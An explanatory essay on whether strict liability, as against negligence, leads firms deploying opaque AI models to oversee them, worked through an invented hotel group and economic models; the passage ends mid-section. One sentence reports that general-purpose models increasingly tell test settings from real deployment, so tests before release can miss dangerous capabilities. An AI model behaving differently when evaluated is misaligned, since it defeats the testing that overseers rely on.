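# Does liability for outcomes, without proof of intent, lead firms to oversee the opaque AI models they use?

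## What is outcome-based liability, and what would real oversight look like?

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. Oertel (2024) explains in *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law* that, in European law, a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless the law gives a specific ground for moving it to somebody else. The most familiar ground is fault, which means that the other party intended the harm or took too little care to avoid it. Outcome-based liability arises from a harm or an effect, without proof that the firm intended the result. The term covers rules that lawyers usually study separately, such as liability for defective products, strict liability for dangerous activities and parts of competition law. Negligence also requires no proof of intent, but it judges how a party behaved, so it serves below as the point of comparison.

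Artificial intelligence has made the choice between these rules contentious. Firms now use models whose reasoning nobody can reliably read, and a person harmed by one may struggle to show that anyone was careless. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, called across-the-board strict liability a mistake, partly because some AI activities are much more dangerous than others. The case for strict liability rests partly on the prediction that firms will work harder to prevent harm if they must pay for all of it. That prediction could fail if firms instead spend the money on producing documents for their lawyers.

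### A hotel group with one model

The example used here is an invented group of forty hotels that licenses a single opaque model from a software firm. The model sets room rates, ranks job applicants, and controls the hot-water system. Each use can hurt different people. Guests may pay more than they would in a competitive market, and so may guests of rival hotels if the rivals' prices follow. A qualified applicant may be ranked at the bottom of every list. The hot-water system may scald people if the water is too hot, or let legionella bacteria grow if the water in the tank is too cool.

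The software firm is the developer and the hotel group is the deployer. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, calls a developer a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hotel group could also become a provider by having a system built for it and putting it into service under its own name. The guest and the applicant hold neither role, and neither chose the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, adds the cloud provider and the individual user to the parties who might share responsibility.

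Claimants will often sue the deployer. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the English position for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. According to *AI liability*, a summary of that statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses it could not foresee. That leaves the builder of the application and the deployer more exposed to claims. Law Gazette reported the blunter argument that in most real examples somebody decided to use AI for a purpose, and that use caused the harm.

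### The ladder of liability rules

Five rules matter for the hotel group. They differ in what a claimant has to prove.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A guilty state of mind in some person, plus the harm and its cause | Nothing |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, a loss that the breach caused, and that the loss was foreseeable | Intent |
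| Liability for a defect | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between them | Intent and, at least formally, carelessness |
| Effects-based rule | An actual or likely effect on the market, plus any conduct the rule requires, such as an agreement | Intent to produce the effect |
| Full strict liability | Harm, and that it came from a thing or activity the rule covers | Intent, carelessness and usually a defect |

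Deceit, the English civil wrong of causing someone loss by lying, shows how much a claimant must prove when liability depends on intent. The claimant must show that a person knew or believed the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was, and that someone was meant to act on it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have reviewed the particular output, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the system's settings, objectives or deployment. If a similar test applied to hotel room rates, a revenue manager who configured the pricing model never to undercut a rival would have a purpose that a court could identify, but one who asked only for more revenue might not, even if the resulting prices were the same.

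In a negligence case, the court examines the defendant's conduct rather than its state of mind. Suppose the model sends water at 70 °C to a shower and burns a guest. The guest must show that the hotel took less care than a reasonable hotel would and that this lapse caused the burn. In American courts, the guest must show that this is more than 50 per cent likely, according to Lawfare. The court would look at whether anyone at the hotel tested the system, fitted a mixing valve, or responded to the first complaint. Because the court examines the hotel, a case against a deployer mostly avoids a common puzzle that Henderson mentions, which is how a self-driving car could be "negligent" at all. The UK taskforce thinks that professionals who use AI are likely to be in breach if they skip due diligence on a new system or fail to oversee its outputs. Negligence does not cover a burn that happens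 despite reasonable care, a gap that people raised in the taskforce's consultation, according to Law Gazette.

Liability for a defect depends on the product rather than on the hotel's conduct. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Such a standard can still lead back to asking whether someone took enough care. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that "strict" product liability in the United States has moved towards negligence. A claimant who challenges a design must show a reasonable alternative, and one who challenges the warnings must show that they were inadequate. Liability remains fully strict only for manufacturing defects. Bertolini similarly argues that the EU's earlier directive, from 1985, restored the logic of fault "under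 the guise of strict liability". The American design test looks especially awkward for an opaque model, because the burnt guest would have to propose a safer design for a system whose workings nobody can read.

Under an effects-based rule in competition law, an authority doesn't need to find an email showing that someone planned to raise prices. But effect alone is seldom enough. The main EU and US prohibitions apply to agreements between firms or to the conduct of a firm with market power, so a hotel group that charges high rates without either ordinarily breaks no competition rule. EU equality law has a comparable rule for rejected job applicants. A practice that looks neutral but puts people of one sex or age at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can justify it.

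Full strict liability is narrower in practice than its name suggests. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model text that a group of scholars published in 2005, impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, which must carry a highly significant risk of damage even when everyone takes due care and must not be a matter of common usage. Oertel notes that the scholars' commentary treats even a pipeline network that supplies the population with energy and water as common usage, so the hot-water plant would almost certainly fail the second condition. French law goes much further. The keeper of a tangible thing is liable for the harm it causes, even if the thing is neither defective nor especially dangerous, and French courts have applied the rule to ladders, bowling balls and carpets. Belgian law has a similar rule but requires a defect. A boiler is plainly a tangible thing, but a ranking of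 job applicants is hard to describe as one.

The labels "fault liability" and "strict liability" can mislead about how strict a rule is. *Art 4:201 PETL* (Steininger, 2023) describes the two as ends of a continuum. Dutch law formally bases a driver's liability towards passengers on fault, but it sets a standard of skill that hardly anyone could meet. Austrian law makes the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable but releases a keeper who proves that he took all due care. Other rules still require fault but reverse the burden of proof, so the defendant loses if nobody can establish what happened. This may happen often with an opaque model.

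The hotel's position resembles that of an NHS trust under English law. The UK taskforce thinks a trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. Employers also owe their staff a duty they cannot delegate, so a housekeeper scalded by the plant might have an easier claim than a guest with the same burn.

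Even when liability doesn't require intent, the injured person almost always has to prove causation. A strictly liable company pays even if it took all due care, but the injured person still has to connect the company's action to the injury, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The scalded guest can do that without much trouble. An applicant who sues over a lost job has to show that she lost it because of the ranking and not because other applicants were stronger, and she may not even know that a model ranked her.

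### What opacity hides and what it leaves visible

An opaque model produces outputs without reasons that its user can reliably read. The UK taskforce lists this difficulty alongside two others that often accompany it: outputs are hard to predict from inputs, and users have limited control over them. In the hotel group, nobody can say why an applicant came 212th, whether a gap in her work history counted against her, or how the plant controls will respond to a cold snap unlike any in the training data. If the hotel group asks the model for an explanation, the answer is another output and may not match the process behind the ranking. The developer may also leave out a failed test or a change of version if the contract doesn't require it to disclose them.

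The group can still see what goes into the model (booking data, application forms, sensor readings) and what comes out. It can keep logs, count errors and read complaints. It can also give the model the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the ranks. A&O Shearman mentions simulations with different inputs as a way to prove causation at trial, and a deployer could run them before anyone sues. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

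But the hotel group can see a model's output without knowing whether it is wrong, and how well it can check varies widely across its three uses. It can check whether the water is too hot with a thermometer. It can see its own room rates, but it can't measure what they would have been under full competition. In hiring, it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, though it can compare success rates for men and women if it recorded each applicant's sex.

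Logs exist only if someone turned logging on, and *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or the deployer controlled the logging. The UK taskforce similarly says that where a defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty, an English court may draw inferences or view the claimant's evidence more favourably.

### Telling oversight from defensive documentation

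Oversight means testing, monitoring, reviewing, limiting or stopping a model in ways that change what it does to people. Defensive documentation means records that a firm makes mainly to protect itself in a dispute and that have little or no effect on the risk. The two can look identical from outside. A reasonably good test is whether the step would change the expected harm even if no court ever saw the record.

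Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A step can therefore pass the test by making harm either less likely or less severe, whatever the motive. If the group fits an alarm purely from fear of lawsuits, the alarm still counts, and supporters of strict liability would say the rule had worked.

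The first method is sampling, in which a recruiter re-reads, say, 100 randomly chosen applications each week. If the model misjudges 2 per cent of applications, the chance that the sample contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. For a fault that affects one application in a thousand, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Sampling reduces harm only if the recruiter also recognises the fault and someone with the authority to redo the ranking or stop using the model does so.

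A price ceiling more easily counts as real oversight. A rule in the booking system that rejects any rate above €400 limits how much a guest can lose, and it would work just as well if nobody documented it. But a ceiling has no effect if it is above every price the model picks, and a €400 limit will not stop the model from keeping ordinary rates at €220 when competition would have brought them down to €180.

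Filing the vendor's certificate does not count as real oversight, because it does not change the prices, the rankings or the water. Reading it before the purchase does count, if a poor result would have led the group to pick another supplier or keep the model away from the boilers. Even a careful reader should not rely on it too heavily. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that general-purpose models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities.

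It is harder to say whether a clerk who signs every output provides real oversight. A clerk who approves prices for forty hotels, each with five room types repriced four times a day, must sign 800 prices, or one every 36 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Without comparison figures or the power to refuse a price, the clerk only adds a signature. If the clerk instead saw only the prices that moved by more than a fifth, and could block them, the review may well count as real oversight. But even signing without checking the prices could have some value in court, given the taskforce's view that leaving a human out of the loop is likely to be negligent.

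Many records can both prevent harm and help a firm defend itself in court. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that "documentation matters" in negligence cases over AI, since testing protocols and monitoring practices may bear on whether a harm was foreseeable. A hotel temperature log that sounds an alarm when a shower passes 50 °C makes a scald less likely, and it may also help the hotel's lawyers later. It counts as real oversight because of the alarm. The same log without an alarm, in a folder that no engineer opens, does not count, though a judge might find the two logs hard to tell apart.

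## Why might liability without fault lead a deployer to check a model it cannot see into?

The economic case for strict liability is that if the hotel group must pay for every scald, it will buy a temperature alarm whenever the alarm costs less than the scalds it prevents, whereas it has no financial reason to buy one if it never pays. Shavell (1980) modelled this reasoning mathematically in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* and used the model to compare the two rules. He assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run and that firms are risk neutral, meaning they treat a 10 per cent chance of paying €100,000 the same as a certain bill for €10,000.

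### Care, activity and what a court can observe

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates the argument with an accident that causes a loss of 100.

| Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total of care costs and expected harm. Moving from moderate to high care would cost another 3 and prevent only 2 of expected harm. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm.

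A strictly liable firm pays for both its care and the harm, so it bears the total cost in the last column and chooses moderate care. Under negligence, it makes the same choice if the court requires moderate care, because it then spends 3 and owes nothing, whereas it would expect to pay 15 if it took no care. Strict liability therefore encourages care no more than negligence does, as long as the court can observe what the firm did and knows what it should have done.

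Those conditions are hard to meet. Under strict liability, the court in this model needs to know only the size of the loss. Under negligence, it must also determine how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been, which requires knowing what each precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. In Shavell's example, a court may be able to establish a driver's speed but can hardly establish how often the driver looked in the rear-view mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver a legal reason to watch the speed, while strict liability also gives a reason to check the mirror. Much of the work of overseeing an opaque model is similarly hard for a court to verify. At the hotel, a court can tell whether somebody fitted a mixing valve, but it would struggle to find out how closely an engineer read the temperature log, or whether a recruiter who noticed one odd ranking looked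 for others like it.

The rules also have different effects on a firm's activity level, which is how much of a risky activity it does. Shavell extends the example by letting the firm repeat the activity, taking moderate care each time.

| Activity level | Benefit to the firm | Cost of care | Expected harm | Benefit minus care | Benefit minus care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
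| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 59 | 19 |

A careful firm under negligence never pays for the harm, so it chooses the activity level that maximizes benefit minus the cost of care, which is level 3. A strictly liable firm also subtracts the harm, so it chooses level 2, which is best for society. A firm with no liability would drop the precautions and choose level 4. For the hotel group, the activity level includes how many applications it lets the model rank and whether it connects the model to the boilers.

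A court could close this gap by treating too much activity as negligent, but courts rarely do. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or in this case how many job applications a hotel group ought to rank by machine. Shavell points out in the 1980 article that the same problem affects anything the standard of care leaves out. If courts do not consider a firm's spending on safety research, for example, the firm will spend too little on it. Testing an opaque model closely resembles safety research, so this brief remark may be the most relevant part of the article for AI.

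Courts could partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient, since expensive precautions make the activity itself less attractive. But if the standard becomes too expensive to meet, firms will prefer to breach it and pay for the harm, which in effect makes them strictly liable.

The need for liability also depends on whether the victims are customers and how much they know about the risk. If hotel guests knew the scalding risk at each hotel, they would avoid the dangerous ones, so hotels would take care even without liability. If guests know only the average risk, a safer hotel can't charge more for being safe, so liability is needed, but either negligence or strict liability will work. If guests misjudge even the average, only strict liability gives the right result, because it makes the room price include the expected harm whether or not guests think about it.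 This last case probably applies to the hot-water plant, since guests seldom know what controls the boiler. Rejected applicants buy nothing from the group, so they can't make it more careful by taking their business elsewhere.

The argument is weaker where the people at risk could also prevent the harm. Shavell proves that no liability rule can then make both sides choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. A guest can test the shower by hand, and reducing damages for careless guests would preserve their incentive to test it. But an applicant can do almost nothing about a faulty ranking, and a guest can do nothing about bacteria in the tank.

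### Paying to learn where the model fails

The model of care and activity assumes that the firm already knows how dangerous its activity is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, dropped that assumption and asked whether liability would lead a firm to find out. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether it considers only how much care the firm took or also whether the firm chose to become informed.

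Information is useful because it lets a firm match its precautions to the risk. A firm that doesn't know whether an activity is safe or dangerous must choose one level of care for the average case, which is too much if the activity is safe and too little if it is dangerous. An informed firm can choose the right level for each case. Bajtelsmit and Thistle calculate the social saving from information as the uninformed firm's total cost (care plus expected harm) minus the informed firm's average total cost. A strictly liable, risk-neutral firm receives all of this saving, so it will pay for any test that costs less than the saving it expects.

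This incentive matters most for opaque models because their failures are hard to predict from their design. An engineer can inspect a boiler and list the ways it might fail, but nobody can do this reliably for the hiring model, so the group must feed it applications and study the rankings. A court deciding whether the group tested enough would face the same difficulty, because it would need to know what further tests would have found, and perhaps nobody ran them. Under strict liability, the court does not have to answer that question. The decision about how much to test is left to the firm, which has the best access to the model's outputs and pays if it decides badly.

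Louis Kaplow and Shavell observed in 1996 that information about harm cannot influence a decision a firm has already made, so the timing of the tests is important. An audit of last year's rankings can improve this year's, but it does not help the people the group has already turned away.

A negligence rule sometimes leads firms to learn too little, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that it can also lead them to learn too much. A firm that learns exactly what the standard requires can avoid all liability by meeting it, so the information may be worth more to the firm than to society. Some of the money a firm spends on investigating a model could therefore go toward working out what the law requires.

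Strict liability can also discourage a firm from learning about its product when a test might expose the firm. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies products whose harm nobody can discover until some consumers have suffered it. A strictly liable seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Lee finds that correcting this would take punitive damages tailored to the events, and that immunity for such harm could be a simpler solution. Ben-Shahar's *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* shows that liability can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to learn about products already in use.

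Both papers concern sellers, but a deployer could be in a similar position. If the hotel group tests its hiring model in the third year of use, it may discover that it has wrongly rejected people for two years, and the test report may be the first evidence those people could use. The group therefore probably has a stronger incentive to test the model before switching it on than after years of use.

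### A hiring model that makes 10,000 decisions

To put these incentives in money terms, suppose the hotel group's hiring model ranks 10,000 applications a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Each of the 100 errors does €5,000 of harm to an applicant, or €500,000 in total. A recruiter can review an application for €20. Reviewing all of them costs €200,000 and catches 60 of the errors, which prevents €300,000 of harm.

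The group then tests the model and finds that the errors cluster, perhaps among applicants with foreign qualifications or long gaps in their work history. Reviewing only the riskiest 2,000 applications costs €40,000 and catches 45 errors.

| Policy | Cost of review | Errors caught | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €0 | 0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Review all 10,000 | €200,000 | 60 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
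| Review the riskiest 2,000 | €40,000 | 45 | €275,000 | €315,000 |

A strictly liable group would choose the targeted review, even though it lets through 15 more errors than a full review, because catching those 15 would cost another €160,000 and prevent only €75,000 of harm. Knowing where the errors cluster reduces the total cost from €400,000 to €315,000, so the group should be willing to pay up to €85,000 a year for that knowledge. But it can't be sure beforehand that the errors cluster. If it thought there was a one-in-four chance that they do, a conclusive test would be worth about €21,000.

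If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent and reviewers catch the same share of errors, full review prevents €150,000 of harm but costs €200,000, so the group would rightly stop full review. Targeted review would prevent about €112,500 of harm for €40,000. Full review is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 0.67 per cent, while targeted review is worth its cost down to about 0.18 per cent.

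Now suppose that the group faces a negligence rule and that the court can establish only whether a reviewer existed. The group could hire a clerk for €30,000 a year who signs every ranking and catches five errors. He prevents only €25,000 of harm, but he protects the group from liability for the other €475,000, so hiring him is its cheapest option. Under strict liability, hiring him would waste money, because his signature would not protect the group and he prevents less harm than he costs. The main theoretical reason to expect less defensive documentation under strict liability is that a record of care is worth less to a firm that has to pay anyway.

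The comparison would change if the court could see how the group reviewed its applications and knew that the errors clustered, because it could then demand the targeted review. The group would spend €40,000 on that review and owe nothing, and applicants would be as well protected as under strict liability, at least for a given number of applications.

The group would still use the model more under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that the model saves €25 of recruiters' time per application and that recruiters working by hand make no errors. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors wherever they look, the riskiest 2,000 applications contain 75 of the 100 errors. Reviewing each of these applications costs €20 and leaves about €75 of expected harm, which together far exceed the €25 saved. A strictly liable group would therefore rank them by hand and use the model only for the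 other 8,000, where the expected harm is about €16 each. A group that can satisfy a negligence court by reviewing the 2,000 would use the model for all 10,000, because it saves €25 on each application it reviews, spends €20 on the review and leaves the remaining harm to the applicants.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

The hiring example treats the model's error rate as fixed, but the developer could lower it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether the developer or the deployer should pay when both can reduce the harm. They write about doctors, lawyers and engineers who rely on generative AI, but their analysis also applies to the hotel group's boilers.

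Suppose the group can keep the water tank at its usual temperature, which is safe and gains it nothing extra, or run the tank cooler, which saves energy worth V. With probability q, the plumbing is in a condition that lets legionella grow in cooler water. If the group runs the tank cooler in that case, somebody suffers harm H, which is larger than V, and the group suffers a reputational loss d. The group gets advice from an AI model on whether running the tank cooler is safe. The model's accuracy is ρ, the probability that its advice rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss. An engineer can check favourable advice at a cost of k, and the check exposes unsound advice with probability m.

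The developer moves first. It decides how much to spend on raising ρ above a baseline that everyone knows, and sets a price. The group, which cannot observe what the developer spent, then decides whether to buy the model, whether to check the advice and finally how to run the tank.

De Chiara and colleagues plot a case in which V is 4, H is 20, d is 4, q is 0.3, m is 0.8 and k is 0.2. At an accuracy of 0.5, if the group is liable for the harm, following favourable advice without a check is worth 0.6 to it on average, and checking first is worth 1.12. The check reduces the probability of illness from 7.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so the group sends the engineer. It makes the right decision because its own gain is the same as society's: it receives the energy savings, pays for the check and the harm, and bears the damage to its reputation. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule, which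 they call operator liability, always gives the deployer the right incentive to check and to choose between the safe and the risky action.

If the developer must pay for the harm, the group instead follows the advice without a check, because doing so is worth 2.1 to the group and checking first is worth only 1.42. The group would still suffer some damage to its reputation, but too little to justify paying the engineer and sometimes giving up the energy savings.

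Making the developer liable instead has the advantage of leading it to improve the model. If the deployer pays for the harm, accuracy stays at the baseline, because the developer doesn't bear the cost of errors and can't charge more for an improvement that the buyer cannot see. If the developer pays and nobody checks the advice, a small increase in ρ reduces its expected bill at a rate of qH/2 per unit, or 3 in this example. The developer keeps investing until further improvement would cost more than it saves. With the cost function that De Chiara and colleagues use for their graph, accuracy rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

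Which rule is better depends on whether the check or the extra accuracy is worth more. At a baseline of 0.5, the firms' combined value minus the harm is 1.12 if the deployer is liable and about 0.99 if the developer is. At a baseline of 0.8, the figures are 2.04 and 2.19, so developer liability is better. The two rules are about equal at 0.65.

This is why De Chiara and colleagues favour making the deployer liable only where that is needed to get it to check. In their example, a liable deployer checks when the model's accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.89. Below that range it doesn't trust the model enough to run the tank cooler, and above it checking is no longer worthwhile. Outside the range, deployer liability brings no benefit and loses the developer's investment. Even within the range, developer liability is better once the baseline is good enough. The best rule may therefore change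 as models improve.

A better model can also lead a deployer to stop checks that are still worthwhile. Suppose the developer is liable and the hotel group's reputational loss is 20 instead of 4. At an accuracy of 0.82, the group checks the advice to protect its reputation. At 0.85, the check costs the group slightly more than it gains, so it stops. It ignores the harm that the check would still prevent, because the developer pays for that harm. The probability of illness rises from about 0.5 per cent to 2.25 per cent, and total value falls from 2.02 to 1.78. These figures hold the developer's spending fixed. If the developer responded by improving the model further, that could make up for some or all of the loss, so De Chiara and colleagues say only that a better baseline may reduce total value. A liable deployer would not stop too soon, because it would bear the harm itself.

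Better human reviewers can weaken the developer's incentive to make its model accurate. When the developer is liable and expects the deployer to check, its gain from each unit of accuracy falls from 3 to 0.6, because the engineer will catch most of the unsound advice. The developer may therefore leave more of the work to the engineer than it should.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider conditional liability, under which the deployer pays for harm unless it checked the advice, in which case the developer pays. This resembles a negligence rule for deployers. It can encourage both checking by the deployer and investment by the developer, because the developer still pays for harm that gets past a check. But it leads to more checking than is efficient, and its success depends on what a court can verify.

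If the court can verify that the engineer did a check but not what the engineer found, then with the original numbers and an accuracy of 0.5, the group's best strategy is to pay for the check, ignore the result and run the tank cooler anyway. This is worth 1.98 to the group, against 1.42 if it acts on the result. Total value falls to 0.48, which is less than with no check. The check is then defensive documentation in the strict sense, since it costs money and shifts liability to the developer without preventing any illness. If the court can also verify the result, a group that ignores a warning remains liable, and the check becomes useful again. Where a court can verify that a check took place, operator liability can do better than conditional liability only if, among other conditions, the deployer has little reputation at stake and the court cannot verify the result.

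These results depend heavily on the assumption that the deployer cannot observe how accurate the model is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, operator liability would lead to efficient investment as well as efficient checking, because buyers would pay more for a better model. A chain of forty hotels that keeps records of errors may learn much about accuracy over several years, and it could share this with other buyers. Contracts might help too. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generates, and suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to invest in avoiding the harm. They are more doubtful about contracts that depend on whether the deployer checked, since that is hard to verify.

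### How far to trust the theory, and the case for negligence

Both models assume that firms know the size and probability of the harm, or know enough to work out what a test is worth. The hotel group knows that reviewing an application costs €20, but the 1 per cent error rate and the €5,000 of harm are much harder to establish. If managers believed that the model was wrong only once in a thousand applications, they would expect the targeted review to cost €40,000 and prevent only €22,500 of harm. They would cancel it, even if they were strictly liable and the true error rate was ten times higher. They might eventually learn the true rate from applicants' claims, but only if applicants find out about the errors and sue.

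For this reason, the incentive is probably strongest for the hot-water plant, where errors are easiest to measure, weaker for hiring and weakest for room rates. The group also keeps the extra money that overcharged guests pay, so it has a reason to look for overcharging only if the damages it expects to pay would cancel that gain.

The models also assume that injurers can pay what they owe. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that if either firm could not pay, the best allocation of liability would change and regulation before any harm occurs might be necessary. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also weaken the incentive to learn.

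These models also assume that users are highly rational. The deployer in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's model cannot see how much the developer invested but correctly infers the resulting accuracy from the developer's incentives. A revenue manager with forty hotels to run is unlikely to do this. The engineer's check also exposes unsound advice with the same probability every time, whereas real reviewers may get tired or come to trust the model too much. If managers underestimate the risk, they will check too little even when they have to pay for all of the harm. A court might do better by requiring a specific precaution, if it chose the right one.

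Another argument for negligence is that the activity-level advantage of strict liability can be small. Shavell says that it matters for blasting, which is dangerous even with every reasonable precaution, but matters little for mowing a lawn. Henderson objects to strict liability for all AI activities because some are much more dangerous than others, which fits Shavell's reasoning. This reasoning would support strict liability more readily for a model that controls boilers than for one that suggests breakfast menus.

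Strict liability may also discourage useful activities. Shavell's result assumes that the firm receives the benefits of its activity as well as paying for the harm. If some of the benefits go to other people, a strictly liable firm will do too little of the activity. Suppose a hotel group's tests reveal faults that the developer then fixes for every other customer. The group would bear all the harm from its own use of the model but receive only part of the benefit, so it might decide not to use the model. Under negligence, victims bear the harm that remains after the deployer takes due care, which acts as a kind of subsidy to the deployer. Shavell's analysis generally leaves aside whether such a result is fair to the victims.

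Lando notes in *Two advantages of the negligence rule* that a victim under strict liability may have no incentive to report what the injurer did, which can make it harder for the injurer's insurer to find out. A scalded guest who will be compensated anyway has no reason to ask why the alarm was off. Under negligence, the guest's lawyer must ask, and the answer may help other hotels avoid the same mistake.

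The case for negligence depends heavily on how much of a deployer's oversight a court can reconstruct. A court can reconstruct almost none of a driver's glances in the mirror, but software can leave a much better record. If the hotel group logs its reviews, a court may be able to see how long the recruiter spent on each application, how often she overruled the model and whether anyone changed the settings afterwards. Then the clerk who signs everything would no longer satisfy the court, and negligence could produce almost as much care as strict liability. Negligence would still leave the group free to rank the riskiest 2,000 applications by machine, unless the court was willing to rule that some applications should never have gone to the model.

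## What weakens the incentive, and can the law repair it?

Strict liability gives the hotel group a reason to check its model only if the group expects to pay for the harm and can do something to prevent it. Both conditions often fail, and each remedy has drawbacks.

### Harm that nobody claims for

Rejected applicants seldom learn that a model ranked them, let alone that it ranked them wrongly. If only one wronged applicant in three recovers the €5,000, each error costs the hotel group about €1,667 on average, although it harms the applicant just as much.

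| Policy | Cost of review | Damages avoided if every victim recovers | Damages avoided if one in three recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Review the riskiest 2,000 | €40,000 | €225,000 | €75,000 |

Full review now costs twice what it saves, so the group stops it. The group keeps targeted review, and would drop it only if fewer than about 18 per cent of victims recovered damages. But it can target its review only if it has tested the model, and it now has less reason to test. Knowing where the errors cluster was worth €85,000 a year when every victim recovered. It is now worth about €35,000, because without that knowledge the group would skip review and pay about €167,000 in damages.

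One remedy is to multiply the damages. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) sets damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the firm has to pay. If an error does €5,000 of harm and one victim in three wins compensation, each successful applicant should receive €15,000, which brings the firm's average cost per error back to €5,000. Shavell would use the multiplier for harm that is easy to hide, such as toxic waste that a firm dumps at night. By that reasoning, the multiplier would suit hiring errors but not scalds, since a scalded guest knows what happened and where.

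To set the multiplier, a court must estimate how many victims never sued. Tripling the damages makes the group pay for only 30 per cent of the harm if one victim in ten recovers, but for twice the harm if two in three do, in which case it may give up a useful model. Larger awards also attract more claimants, which lowers the right multiplier. With tripled damages, each claim the group avoids would save it €15,000, which gives it a reason to tell applicants as little as possible.

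Other victims know about the harm but don't sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 1 would cut the probability of a loss of 100 from certainty to 1 per cent, but a lawsuit costs the victim 200. Nobody sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. A guest who overpaid €40 for a room faces much the same problem. A collective action lets many victims share the cost of one case. National Law Review reports that applicants over 40 who were rejected by Workday's hiring software won nationwide class certification in a case against the company in May 2025. But the case puts more pressure on developers than on the employers who use their software, because the defendant is the supplier.

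Collective actions are still expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. For pollution that affects millions of people, he thinks even class actions would probably cost more than the alternatives if courts had to measure each victim's loss. Courts could save money by awarding rough averages instead. When the hotel group decides how much to spend on review, it knows only the average harm from a wrong ranking, so a fixed sum per applicant would give it nearly the same incentive. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a federal compensation scheme for certain AI harms, modelled on workers' compensation, that would pay benefits from a fixed schedule without a trial. The scheme would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered, so setting benefits too low would weaken every firm's incentive.

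The need to prove causation is a further obstacle. Suppose that each year two guests catch Legionnaires' disease from the group's water and three catch it elsewhere, and nobody can tell the cases apart. The probability that the group caused any one case is 40 per cent, so a court that requires more than 50 per cent will never hold it liable. If the group caused three of the five cases, the probability would be 60 per cent and it would pay for all five. Under proportional liability, which courts have sometimes adopted, the group pays 40 per cent of the damages in each of the five cases, which adds up to the harm from the two cases it caused.

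But the court must know how many cases the group's water causes, and the equivalent number for an opaque model may be the hardest to find. Courts have sometimes used market share instead. A careful firm then pays as much as a careless one with the same share, so it gains little from taking care. The EU has instead chosen to make proof easier through disclosure duties and presumptions. If a presumption makes a strictly liable firm pay for harm it did not cause, the firm may take too many precautions or abandon a useful activity.

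### Firms that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm ignores any liability beyond what it owns. Suppose each of the forty hotels belongs to a separate company with €2 million of assets, and an outbreak of legionella would cause €10 million of harm. Better monitoring of the tank costs €60,000 a year and lowers the yearly probability of an outbreak from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This prevents €80,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than the monitoring costs. But the company can lose only €2 million, so monitoring reduces its own expected loss by just €16,000 a year, and the company does not buy it.

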